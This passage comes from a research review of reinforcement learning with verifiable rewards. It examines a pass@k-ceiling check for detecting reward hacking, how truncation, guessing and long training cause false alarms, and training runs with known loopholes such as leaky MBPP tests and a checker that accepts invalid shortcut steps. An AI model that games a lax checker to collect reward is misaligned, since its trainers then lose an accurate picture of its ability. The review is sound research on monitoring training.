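| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Both 1.5B models now show a supported crossing, at some k between about 11 and 63, but neither 7B model does. AceReason stays ahead of its base model up to k = 128.

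The losses come from a small group of problems that the base model sometimes solves and the trained model never does. Yang calls these problems "locked", and they make up 2% to 3% of the total in the runs that fell behind. Truncation and formatting don't explain these failures, since more than 99% of the trained models' responses to locked problems ended normally with a boxed answer. For DeepScaleR and ProRL, more than half of those responses gave the same wrong answer. On one olympiad problem, the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, but the right answer is 179/250. The model mentions the overlap that accounts for the difference in its reasoning, then leaves it out. Without the 33 locked problems, both 1.5B models lead their base model at k = 128 by about a point.

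Some of this is due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 128 tries on average has a 37% chance of failing all of another 128, even if training has changed nothing. In an earlier evaluation, Yang kept sampling on 22 problems that ProRL had failed in all 256 attempts, and 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Most of the locking therefore seems real. Locking makes the averaged check slightly less sensitive, because the base model's successes on these problems raise the ceiling, while the trained model scores zero on them.

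To test much larger values of k, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in five ways, using problems from the same pool of 8,000. Four were short GRPO runs of 100 updates, with 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem or a weaker KL penalty. The fifth was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Yang then tested all five models on 3,000 new problems, taking 256 samples on each and 4,096 fresh samples on the 700 hardest.

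At k = 1, the GRPO run with 8 rollouts was 23 points ahead of the base model. All four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at some k between 178 and 234. At k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, or less than 0.6 of a point, and the bands include zero, so a tie is possible. These runs therefore hardly changed pass@k at k = 4,096, but they were 17 to 30 times shorter than the runs that produced DeepScaleR and ProRL, and longer training might change it more. The fine-tuned model never fell behind the base model, and at k = 4,096 it led by 24 problems, with the band entirely above zero.

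Estimating pass@k for a large k requires drawing that many samples. Yang fitted a statistical model to the first 256 samples to predict the results at 4,096, and the predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five runs. Success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both usually produce no successes in 256 samples, but at k = 4,096 the first gives a pass@k of 98% and the second gives 4%.

Once there are enough samples to cover k, adding problems is a better use of extra computation than adding samples. Yang considers a budget of about a million responses for comparing trained and base pass@k. With 4,000 problems and 128 samples per model on each, the test detects a loss like DeepScaleR's 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems and 512 samples. Because problems differ a great deal from each other, the result depends on which ones the test includes. More samples make the result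 for each problem more precise but don't reduce that source of error.

This advice applies to the check when sampling the whole training set would take too much compute. If the ceiling is about 67%, estimating it from 1,000 randomly chosen training problems gives a standard error of at most 1.5 points, which is small compared with the room below the ceiling in Yue and colleagues' run. Sampling every training problem removes the error from choosing problems at random and leaves only the sampling noise within each problem. The per-problem form of the check is different because it needs enough samples for each problem.

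### Problems that only the trained model solves

In Yang's clean test, only the trained model solved 11 to 22 of the problems, or 1% to 2% of the total. A per-problem check with no tolerance for sampling error would flag each one. At the same rates, a run without reward hacking on 10,000 training problems would produce 100 to 200 flags. A study of more models suggests that most of these flags probably come from sampling the base model too few times.

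Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RLVR models with the models they started from. (Chen Yang and Shan Yang are different researchers.) The base models had all learned to write long chains of reasoning before the reinforcement learning began, most of them by imitating a stronger model. Each model got eight attempts per problem on physics and mathematics problems. The study divides every change in pass@1 into three parts:

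- Finishing is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often after reaching an answer.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

Reach includes a subtraction because eight attempts can miss a problem that a model solves occasionally, and this happens to both the trained and the base model. In a comparison of 18 of the models on 300 physics problems, there were 128 cases where the trained model solved the problem and the base model finished all eight attempts but got them all wrong. There were 153 cases of the reverse. Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four problem sets. Among the 16 models whose base model nearly always finished in time,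 almost all of the gain on physics came from reliability.

Shan Yang then examined 121 problems that only the trained model had solved. With 56 more attempts each, the base models solved 87 of them. Another 22 gains did not recur when Yang drew fresh samples from both models. In nine cases, the base model's answer differed from the key only in its form, such as a formula in place of an option letter. That left three real gains, and two more came from a separate reading of 23 cases, for a total of 5 out of 144. A per-problem check with k = 8 would have flagged all 121 problems, and raising k to 64 would have removed the flag from 72% of them.

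These figures are limited evidence about training. Physics was at most about 1% of the training data for nearly all the models whose developers gave the proportions, so one would not expect much reach there. Competition mathematics, which all 20 models trained on, gave the highest figure, 2.1 points. The definition also excludes problems where the base model failed to finish at least one attempt. Counting such problems as unsolved raises the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points at the 8,000-token limit it trained with.

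Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a smaller test of the same kind. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. The base model's pass@k on these problems was 23.5% at k = 1, 60% at k = 4, 91% at k = 16 and 100% at k = 64.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Du and colleagues chose the problems because the base model failed them on a single attempt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Such problems can still be fairly easy, and the base model solved these on nearly one attempt in four. The 29 problems show that ordinary gains on easy material stay well below the ceiling. They don't test whether training can make a model solve problems it previously failed hundreds of times, as a few runs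 without reward hacking have done on other tasks.

### Truncated responses

Base models usually run into the token limit more often than trained models do, which lowers the ceiling and can set off a false alarm. Chen Yang's results show how large the effect can be. The lead in the last two columns is that of the trained model over the base model, on the same 1,000 problems:

| Trained model | Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k |
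|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B | 8,000 | 78.4% | 2.1% | +26.2 points | +38.1 (k = 128) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 8,000 | 78.4% | 3.2% | +42.1 points | +29.4 (k = 128) |

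DeepScaleR's lead over its base model at k = 1 fell by more than half when the token limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000. Much of the lead at the lower limit came from the base model running out of tokens rather than from DeepScaleR being better at mathematics.

The last two rows have the same base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed to stop on 78.4% of its responses. Both trained versions stayed ahead of it at every k up to 128. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens did not help. The base model still hit the limit on 76.9% of its responses and its pass@1 stayed at 4.3%, so it apparently tends to keep generating until it is cut off, whatever the limit.

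A large k makes up for truncation only on easy problems. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 10% of the responses it finishes, and the length limit cuts off 78.4% of its responses at random. Its success rate falls to 2.2%, but its pass@128 is still 94%. On a problem it gets right in 1% of finished responses, truncation lowers pass@128 from 72% to 24%. The ceiling drops most on hard problems, which is also where a per-problem check is most likely to give a false alarm.

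In Chen Yang's figures, SimpleRL-Zoo leads by 38.1 points, so the base model's pass@128 was at most 61.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero's pass@1 was about 46%, at most about 16 points below the base model's pass@128. Both gains look legitimate, since learning to stop and give an answer is a real improvement, but a ceiling measured on a base model that rambles treats that improvement as suspicious.

Shan Yang found the same pattern across the 20 models. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the total change in scores. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the base models' score from 44% to 80%, compared with 68% for the trained models at the original limit. On problems where training had helped at 8,000 tokens, the base models' score rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the trained models. A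 longer limit therefore closed most of the gap for these base models, which do stop when they have enough tokens.

The error can also go the other way, making trained models look further below the base model's ceiling than they should. Training with a generous token limit teaches some models to write longer solutions, so they finish less often than their base model under a tight limit. Chen Yang found that a 2,000-token limit on programming problems cut off 50% of the base model's responses and 61% to 82% of the trained models' responses, and that the trained models did worse at every k up to 64.

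An answer in the wrong format lowers the measured score in much the same way as a truncated one. Du and colleagues scored another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways. The strict score required the answer wrapper that the model saw in training, and the lenient score accepted a correct answer in any form. Reinforcement learning raised the share of responses with the wrapper from 9% to 53% and the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. They then shifted the base model's activations toward the features that training had strengthened, which are mostly about layout. That alone raised its strict score to 19.2%. With a strict checker, a model can therefore more than triple its reward early in training mainly by learning where to put the answer. If the base model rarely gets the format right, its pass@k sets too low a ceiling.

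### Lucky guesses

Guessing has the opposite effect and raises the ceiling, because an answer-matching checker accepts lucky answers. If a model could not solve an AIME problem and picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random, its pass@256 would be 23% and its pass@1,024 would be 64%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@k of 99% by k = 16. A higher ceiling lets a hack grow further without being noticed.

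Yue and colleagues' hand checks suggest that guessing played a modest part in their results. Besides the grade-school problems, they checked the 2024 AIME. They first asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right this way, in less than about 5% of attempts, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had solved seven hard problems (those with a success rate below 5%) among the 18. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had solved six, of which four had a sound solution. These checks show that the base model can really solve some hard problems, but they are weaker evidence of how much guessing inflates the ceiling on an unfiltered set, because the numbers are tiny and the filter had already removed the problems that were easiest to guess.

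In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that guessing explains much of the crossing in mathematics. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its chain of thought and its final answer are correct. Another language model grades each chain of thought several times. They applied this measure to DAPO-32B, one of the models in Yue and colleagues' study, and to its base model.

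On ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the base model caught up with the trained model and in some cases overtook it. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, another school competition, and there was none on Minerva.

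The reliability of this result depends on the grading model. Wen and colleagues manually checked the cases where a model had a few correct answers but the grader rejected all of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. This check would find wrongly rejected solutions, but not flawed reasoning that the grader accepts, perhaps more often when it is written in the tidy style of a trained model. They also report one result that doesn't depend on a grading model. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, where solutions are judged by running tests and guessing is nearly impossible, AceReason-7B had a higher pass@k than its base model. This is consistent with its lead in Chen Yang's mathematics test.

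The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues show that base models reach the right answer to most problems if sampled often enough, and Wen and colleagues show that on hard problems with short answers, some of those successes have no valid argument behind them. Grading the base model's reasoning as well as its answers would remove this inflation from the ceiling, but it would also break the inequality that the alarm relies on, because the training checker would still reward the trained model for correct guesses. Grading both models' reasoning would restore the inequality, but it would require a second judge, which could make mistakes. It would also make the ceiling a less reliable limit on honest runs, since DAPO-32B's lead on the AIME means that training had raised the pass@k that such a check would use.

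## Honest training runs that went past the base model

The models in those comparisons learned mostly school and competition mathematics, which appeared many times in their base models' pre-training data. On less familiar tasks, several groups have trained models, without reward hacking, to solve problems that the base model failed in hundreds of attempts. If such problems make up much of a training set, the check wrongly flags an honest run as reward hacking.

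### Shortcuts in a rewriting game

The best-documented case is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The paper introduces a game in which a program can check every step. The game has an alphabet of 20 letters and rules that expand a letter into a short string. Under the rule b → dff, for example, a player may replace b with dff or contract dff back to b. No two letters expand into the same string, so every contraction has only one possible result.

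They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions, then used GRPO to train it on a puzzle. The prompt is a word that came from expanding one letter several times, and the model has to contract it back to that letter. It writes out the whole word before and after each step, and it has 256 tokens in total. On level 1 puzzles, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within that limit. Level 2 puzzles need one step more than fits, level 3 puzzles two more, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3 only. On held-out puzzles, 16 at each level, the base model's pass@k was:

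| k | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

After training, the model reliably solved puzzles at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. It had to find shortcuts to do this, but the checker did not test whether each line obeyed the rules. The checker accepted any response whose lines followed on from one another and that ended in the right letter, so a model could earn the reward by writing a contraction that no rule allows.

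Abdulsalam and colleagues classified every step the model wrote and counted only two kinds of shortcut as valid. One does several contractions in a single line, such as turning bae into a by contracting ae to c and then bc to a. The other makes two unrelated contractions at once. The multi-step shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The number of invalid shortcuts stayed low.

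They also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own accepted responses. It improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. The difference arises because GRPO makes a kind of step more common roughly in proportion to its share among accepted rollouts minus its share among rejected ones. GRPO therefore doesn't reinforce an invalid shortcut that appears in half of the accepted rollouts and half of the rejected ones, while rejection fine-tuning does, because it uses only the accepted rollouts. GRPO can still strongly reinforce a trick that works nearly every time, since such a trick is common among accepted rollouts and almost absent from rejected ones.

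In the paper's main text, the model is given only the word, but in an appendix the prompt also includes the target letter. If the model did know the target, it could have earned the reward on any puzzle with one invalid line, and it is a little surprising that it did not learn to do this in training.

The check would have covered only the puzzles used in training, which were 60% level 1, 20% level 2 and 20% level 3. If these puzzles resembled the held-out ones, the ceiling at k = 256 was about 34%. The paper gives the trained model's scores for 16 attempts rather than one, so it is unclear whether or when the reward passed that ceiling. On levels 4 and 5, the ceiling is zero even at k = 1,024, so any success would have exceeded it.

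The order of steps in pre-training mattered as well. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pre-trained the model on chains that rarely contained several contractions in a row, later training never reliably produced the shortcuts. Adding more contractions that were not in a row barely helped.

### The same experiment with a pretrained model

The game's letters are arbitrary, so a model could memorise profitable strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on simplifying logic circuits, using Alibaba's four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. They gave the gates meaningless names so that the model could not use textbook Boolean algebra, and fine-tuned it on examples that remove one gate at a time. This fine-tuned model is the base model for the check. They then trained it using GRPO, with a limit of 128 tokens and a reward based only on the final answer.

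The base model solved 39 of 40 held-out circuits on which removing one gate at a time fits within the limit. On four harder groups, where a solution has to save one, two, three or four lines, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each group, with 16 attempts per circuit. An exact Boolean test of every line found no accepted solution that relied on an invalid step, so the gains are real. If the 57 solved circuits had been training problems, the per-problem check would have flagged most of them.

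The averaged check might not have flagged the run. Pass@16 is at most 16 times pass@1, so solving 27 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts each implies only that the trained model's pass@1 on that group was at least about 4%.

The trained model could apply what it had learned to new circuits, within limits. Training required it to simplify X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) to X, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" and Y ⊕ Y is always false. It did this on all 20 test circuits that contained the pattern, each with different variable names. It also simplified "X or (Y ⊕ Y)" to X on 7 of 9 circuits, although no training problem had required this. Simplifying "(X and Y) or X" to X relies on a different principle, and the model did not do it on any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

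### A programming language that no model had seen

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the reward stayed near zero for hundreds of steps and then jumped to nearly 100%, which on a training plot looks just like the discovery of a hack. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. One kind of machine removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues made up a text notation for these factories, so it could not have been in any model's pre-training data, and wrote 14 families of new puzzles. In the family called HAS, the factory must accept the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

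The base model solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because no rollout earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one factory in 10,000 passing every test, but the model had improved enough for the next stage to work. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and for about 450 steps fewer than 1% of rollouts passed. The pass rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the 100 held-out puzzles.

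With a pass@k ceiling of zero and a reward near 100%, the check would raise the strongest possible alarm. A factory can only route robots and change their tapes, so it cannot tamper with the program that tests it. This is better evidence against a hack than the held-out score, because a trick that fools the tests on every puzzle would also work on new puzzles.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with training on easier puzzle families first, and the choice of family mattered. Training on the basic families and then on REGEX, which, like HAS, involves finding colour patterns, led to near-complete mastery of HAS. Using COMPR instead of REGEX did not, though it is about as hard; in COMPR, the factory reads the tape as a binary number. Partial credit never led to a complete solution on PREPEND, a harder family.

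They also trained the model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. The share of programs that passed every test jumped to 70% around step 200. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none before training. It stayed near zero on problems that need a new idea, such as those where the starting position makes the ball repeat its path exactly.

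### How hard the training problems have to be

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried to explain why some studies find that RL adds new abilities and others find that it only sharpens existing ones. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had practised. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. GRPO then used problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In the evaluation, a response counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

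On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it used. On longer problems, training on the 11–14 range always raised pass@128, by up to 42%. In 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds abilities only when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult for the base model but not out of reach.

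They advise trainers to pick problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves in k attempts, and to pick again as the model improves. For the first selection, the base model's pass@k ceiling is above zero, which leaves some room for honest improvement. After a few rounds, the run is training on problems that the original base model could not have solved in any practical number of attempts, so a ceiling measured on that model is out of date.

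Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can carry a skill over to a new setting after very little pre-training there. Their generator can put the same kind of problem in different settings, such as zoo animals or teachers in a school. They pre-trained models on problems of all lengths in one setting and varied the share of two-operation problems from another. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

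### Long runs and other training recipes

ProRL, the 1.5B Nvidia model, is the best-known case for long training. According to Sun and colleagues, it surpassed its base model on puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up to the ProRL paper, reports improvements over the base model of 54.8% on logic puzzles, 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. This fits other groups' measurements, in which ProRL improved greatly on graph colouring but solved slightly fewer competition problems than its base model when both had many attempts.

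One part of the recipe directly weakens the ceiling. Training penalises distance from a reference model, but the trainer periodically replaces that reference with the current model, so the penalty stops counting the distance already moved. In the idealised formula, one phase of training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/λ), so m phases multiply them by e^(m/λ). With λ = 0.5, one phase multiplies the odds by 7.4, which is too little for the trained model's success rate to exceed the base model's pass@256 on any problem. Three phases multiply them by 403, which is enough to exceed it on sufficiently hard problems.

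Longer training can also add ability without resets. When Du and colleagues continued a small run for 2,000 steps beyond its apparent plateau, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

The training algorithm also affects pass@k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes one line of GRPO, dividing each rollout's advantage by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. In a group of 16, GRPO gives a lone accepted rollout 2.2 times the weight it gives each of four accepted rollouts. The new rule gives it five times the weight, so rare successes count for more. After 1,000 training steps with this rule on about 50,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters exceeded the base model's pass@k in seven of eight comparisons on standard benchmarks, while GRPO lowered pass@k at large k. The crossings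 that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be partly a product of GRPO. An increase in pass@k does not by itself cause an alarm.

### Arithmetic with no leaked answers

Base models' high pass@k on well-known benchmarks may come partly from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a benchmark newer than both, neither model completed any problem statement. A ceiling measured on leaked problems is too high to be much use in predicting performance on new ones.

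To get problems that no model could have memorised, they generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes. They then trained on 5-step and 10-step expressions. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match is nearly impossible, and they used a graded reward instead. If the model answers a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

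1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1).

The paper's sample problem has the answer 6,490.42. A response of 6,490 earns 0.79, and a rough estimate of 6,400 still earns 0.49.

With a graded reward, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the highest reward among k responses. The same ceiling argument applies, because a model's average reward cannot exceed its own max@k. Training raised the reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B above the base model's max@16, so the check would flag this run. Training with random rewards, or with rewards for wrong answers, did not produce this gain. Even with correct rewards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed the max@16 it had before training.

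Qwen probably succeeded because the base model was already accurate on single operations, and training made it reliable over five or ten, where errors compound. The result has two weaknesses as evidence about the check. The ceiling at k = 16 is low, and the same run might not have passed the ceiling at k = 256. The graded reward also gives credit for close estimates, so some of the gain may come from better approximation rather than correct calculation.

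### Search agents

*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Starting from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, Databricks trained one version for three rounds on TREC-Biogen, where the model writes short biomedical reports that are scored by the share of expected facts they contain. Its average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0, and its max@k improved at every k in each round. After the last round, its max@2 exceeded the base model's max@16.

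An averaged check at k = 16 would still not have flagged this run, because the trained model's max@1 only matched the base model's max@8, which cannot be higher than its max@16. The run gained 19 points and some new ability without reaching that ceiling, so a hack worth 19 points would also have passed the check. At k = 4, the check would probably have raised a false alarm.

Some of the gain seems specific to the training task. On tasks outside the training data, the same model's score rose from 52.9 to 56.7 on technical questions about software and from 45.9 to 50.8 on finding all the entities that match a description. It fell from 72.7 to 68.3 on questions about financial reports.

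Databricks also trained a version on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent must identify one entity from several clues, and gives results for individual prompts. Of the prompts that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. Databricks treats this as direct evidence of new ability, because training excluded prompts that the base model always failed. But some of the result is due to chance, since the base model can fail 16 times on a prompt that it occasionally solves. A per-problem check at k = 16 would flag many prompts like these.

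With agents, the ceiling also depends on how many steps each attempt may take. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) replaces pass@k with PASS@(k,T), where T is the number of interactions. GLM 4.5 Air often used up all 200 of its steps on BrowseComp-Plus without reaching an answer. After one round of training, the model typically finished in about 20. A step limit can therefore lower an agent's ceiling the way truncation lowers a chatbot's. Under the paper's definition, training expands an agent's abilities only if the agent solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly any run could meet that definition, since almost no response has a probability of exactly zero. The check requires only that the base model fail k times.

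### Problems that stay unsolved

In mathematics, common training methods rarely enable models to solve problems that the base model has failed many times. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark of such problems. They began with 53,682 problems from two standard training sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept problems with whole-number answers, removed those that a 7B model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To exclude problems with wrong answer keys, they kept only those for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reproduced the reference answer. They gave 21 smaller models 1,024 attempts at each of the 184 remaining problems. At least one model failed every attempt on 181 of them, and all eleven base models did so on 41. By the benchmark's own ratings, the median problem is only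 moderately difficult for people, at 4 out of 10.

For each trained model, they counted how many of its own base model's failures it could solve in 1,024 attempts. The percentages are theirs, and the counts follow from them:

| Trained model | Training method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| ProRL-1.5B, first version | RLVR | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
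| ProRL-1.5B, second version | RLVR | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RLVR | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

Even the low figures for RLVR somewhat overstate new ability, because the base model would probably have solved a few of these problems in another 1,024 attempts without any training. A single success in 1,024 attempts also adds almost nothing to the training reward, so these gains would hardly change the averaged check. The DeepScaleR model solved only 6 of 115 problems, even though it trained on one of the two source sets and so had probably practised some of the benchmark's problems.

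The last two rows show that small models can learn to solve most of these problems when they have worked solutions to imitate. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that the obstacle for RLVR is finding a solution in the first place. Skywork's training used a higher sampling temperature and a mechanism that keeps responses varied, which may explain its better result.

Two papers from November 2026 found little or no gain beyond the base model. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning on 190 physics problems rarely taught Qwen3-8B to solve any problem that its base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and neither a different reward nor more training changed this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a test on 30 problems. The base model solved 20 of them in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved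 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result. Zero out of ten is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The team also had not tried a recipe like ProRL's.

### When to expect a false alarm

The honest runs that did go past their base models suggest four conditions under which a false alarm is likely:

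- Pre-training covered the task thinly, as with Manufactoria's invented notation. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning makes a difference here. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight from a pre-training checkpoint raised pass@32, but that after fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions it improved little beyond pass@1.
- The base model already has the component skills, and training only has to combine them. Where a component is missing, as in the word problems with 0.1% exposure, honest training tends to fail and the reward stays low.
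- Each problem takes many steps, or the solution barely fits within the token or step limit, so that small gains in reliability or brevity turn near-certain failure into frequent success.
- Training is long or comes in stages, with partial credit, easier problems first, new problems as the model improves, or resets of the reference model. The base model's ceiling then describes a model that training has left far behind.

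A few problems of this kind are not enough to trigger the averaged check. Suppose a share f of the training problems resembles HAS, with a ceiling of 0% and a reward of 100% after training. The rest resemble Yue and colleagues' competition problems at step 450, with a ceiling of 67.2% and a reward of 42.5%. The average reward exceeds the average ceiling only when f > 0.247 × (1 − f), or when f is above about 20%.

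The evidence also comes mostly from small models. The rewriting model has tens of millions of parameters, and most of the others have between 100 million and 8 billion. GLM 4.5 Air is by far the largest. As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have published a base model's pass@k next to the score of the model trained from it. Larger base models are trained on more data and should have higher ceilings, which would make false alarms rarer. But frontier laboratories also train for longer and on agent tasks with many steps, which would make false alarms more common. There is no public data on which effect is stronger.

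## Training runs with a known loophole

Honest runs show when the check raises a false alarm, but finding the hacks it misses requires runs with a known loophole and a count of the hacks. Several groups have trained models this way. None reports the base model's pass@k under the training checker, but their other figures are often enough to estimate it. By these estimates, the check works best when the base model almost never gets a wrong answer past the checker, and many known loopholes let it do so more often.

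### Errors that the base model already makes

The weak tests of MBPP are the best-studied case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, is a preregistered experiment, with its main hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five runs used a checker with the original tests, about three per problem, and five used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same.

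The extra tests accepted 50.4% of the rollouts. The original tests paid 8.37 points more, so they accepted about 58.8%.

The check would have missed this inflation. Before training, the author drew 16 responses to each of the 250 problems from the base model, and for 229 problems at least one response passed the original tests. The base model's pass@16 was therefore about 92%, 33 points above the training reward. The inflation would have had to be about five times as large for the reward to reach that ceiling, and a larger k would raise the ceiling further.

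The per-problem form of the check would have failed on exactly the problems that leaked. The author counted a problem as leaky if any of the 16 base responses passed its original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 leaky problems, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts in training were false positives (accepted by the original tests, rejected by the extra ones), compared with 2.1% on the other 173. But every leaky problem has, by definition, at least one base response that passed its original tests, and with 16 samples and k = 16, one accepted response puts the estimated ceiling at 100%. The check can therefore never raise an alarm on a leaky problem. It can do so only on the 21 problems that the base model never passed, where the first accepted rollout would trigger it, whether or not the program was correct.

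The weak tests were rewarding mistakes that the models already made before training. If training had taught the models to exploit the tests, false positives would have made up a growing share of the rewarded rollouts. Their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. On nine of 11 problems that kept producing false positives, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the false positives of three untrained models as among those of the trained models.

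The odds formula predicts roughly this pattern, with right and wrong programs becoming more common together. Under the formula, wrong programs could still spread on problems where the model rarely finds a right one. In 11.9% of the rollout groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only false positives. This proportion did not grow either.

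The runs may have been too short for a hack to develop, since the paper's counts imply 6,400 rollouts per run, or about 26 per problem. The author therefore trained two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, for 800 steps and again found no growth. For the DeepSeek model, the test could reliably detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The test was much weaker for the Meta model, where it would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time. Both models trained on the same 250 short problems, so the result is weak evidence about longer tasks.

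Missing this leak would have done little damage. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests ended 0.20 points behind the one trained on better tests, and the author puts the upper limit on the gap at 0.75 points. However, the training reward on the original tests overstated how good that model was.

Some of the apparent inflation also comes from errors in the extra tests. The author reviewed all 2,821 false positives using written rules and judged 1,342 (48%) to be wrong programs. In one problem, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters. A faulty reference solution generated the expected values for the extra tests, so the expected output for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. A correct program fails 48 of that problem's 102 tests.

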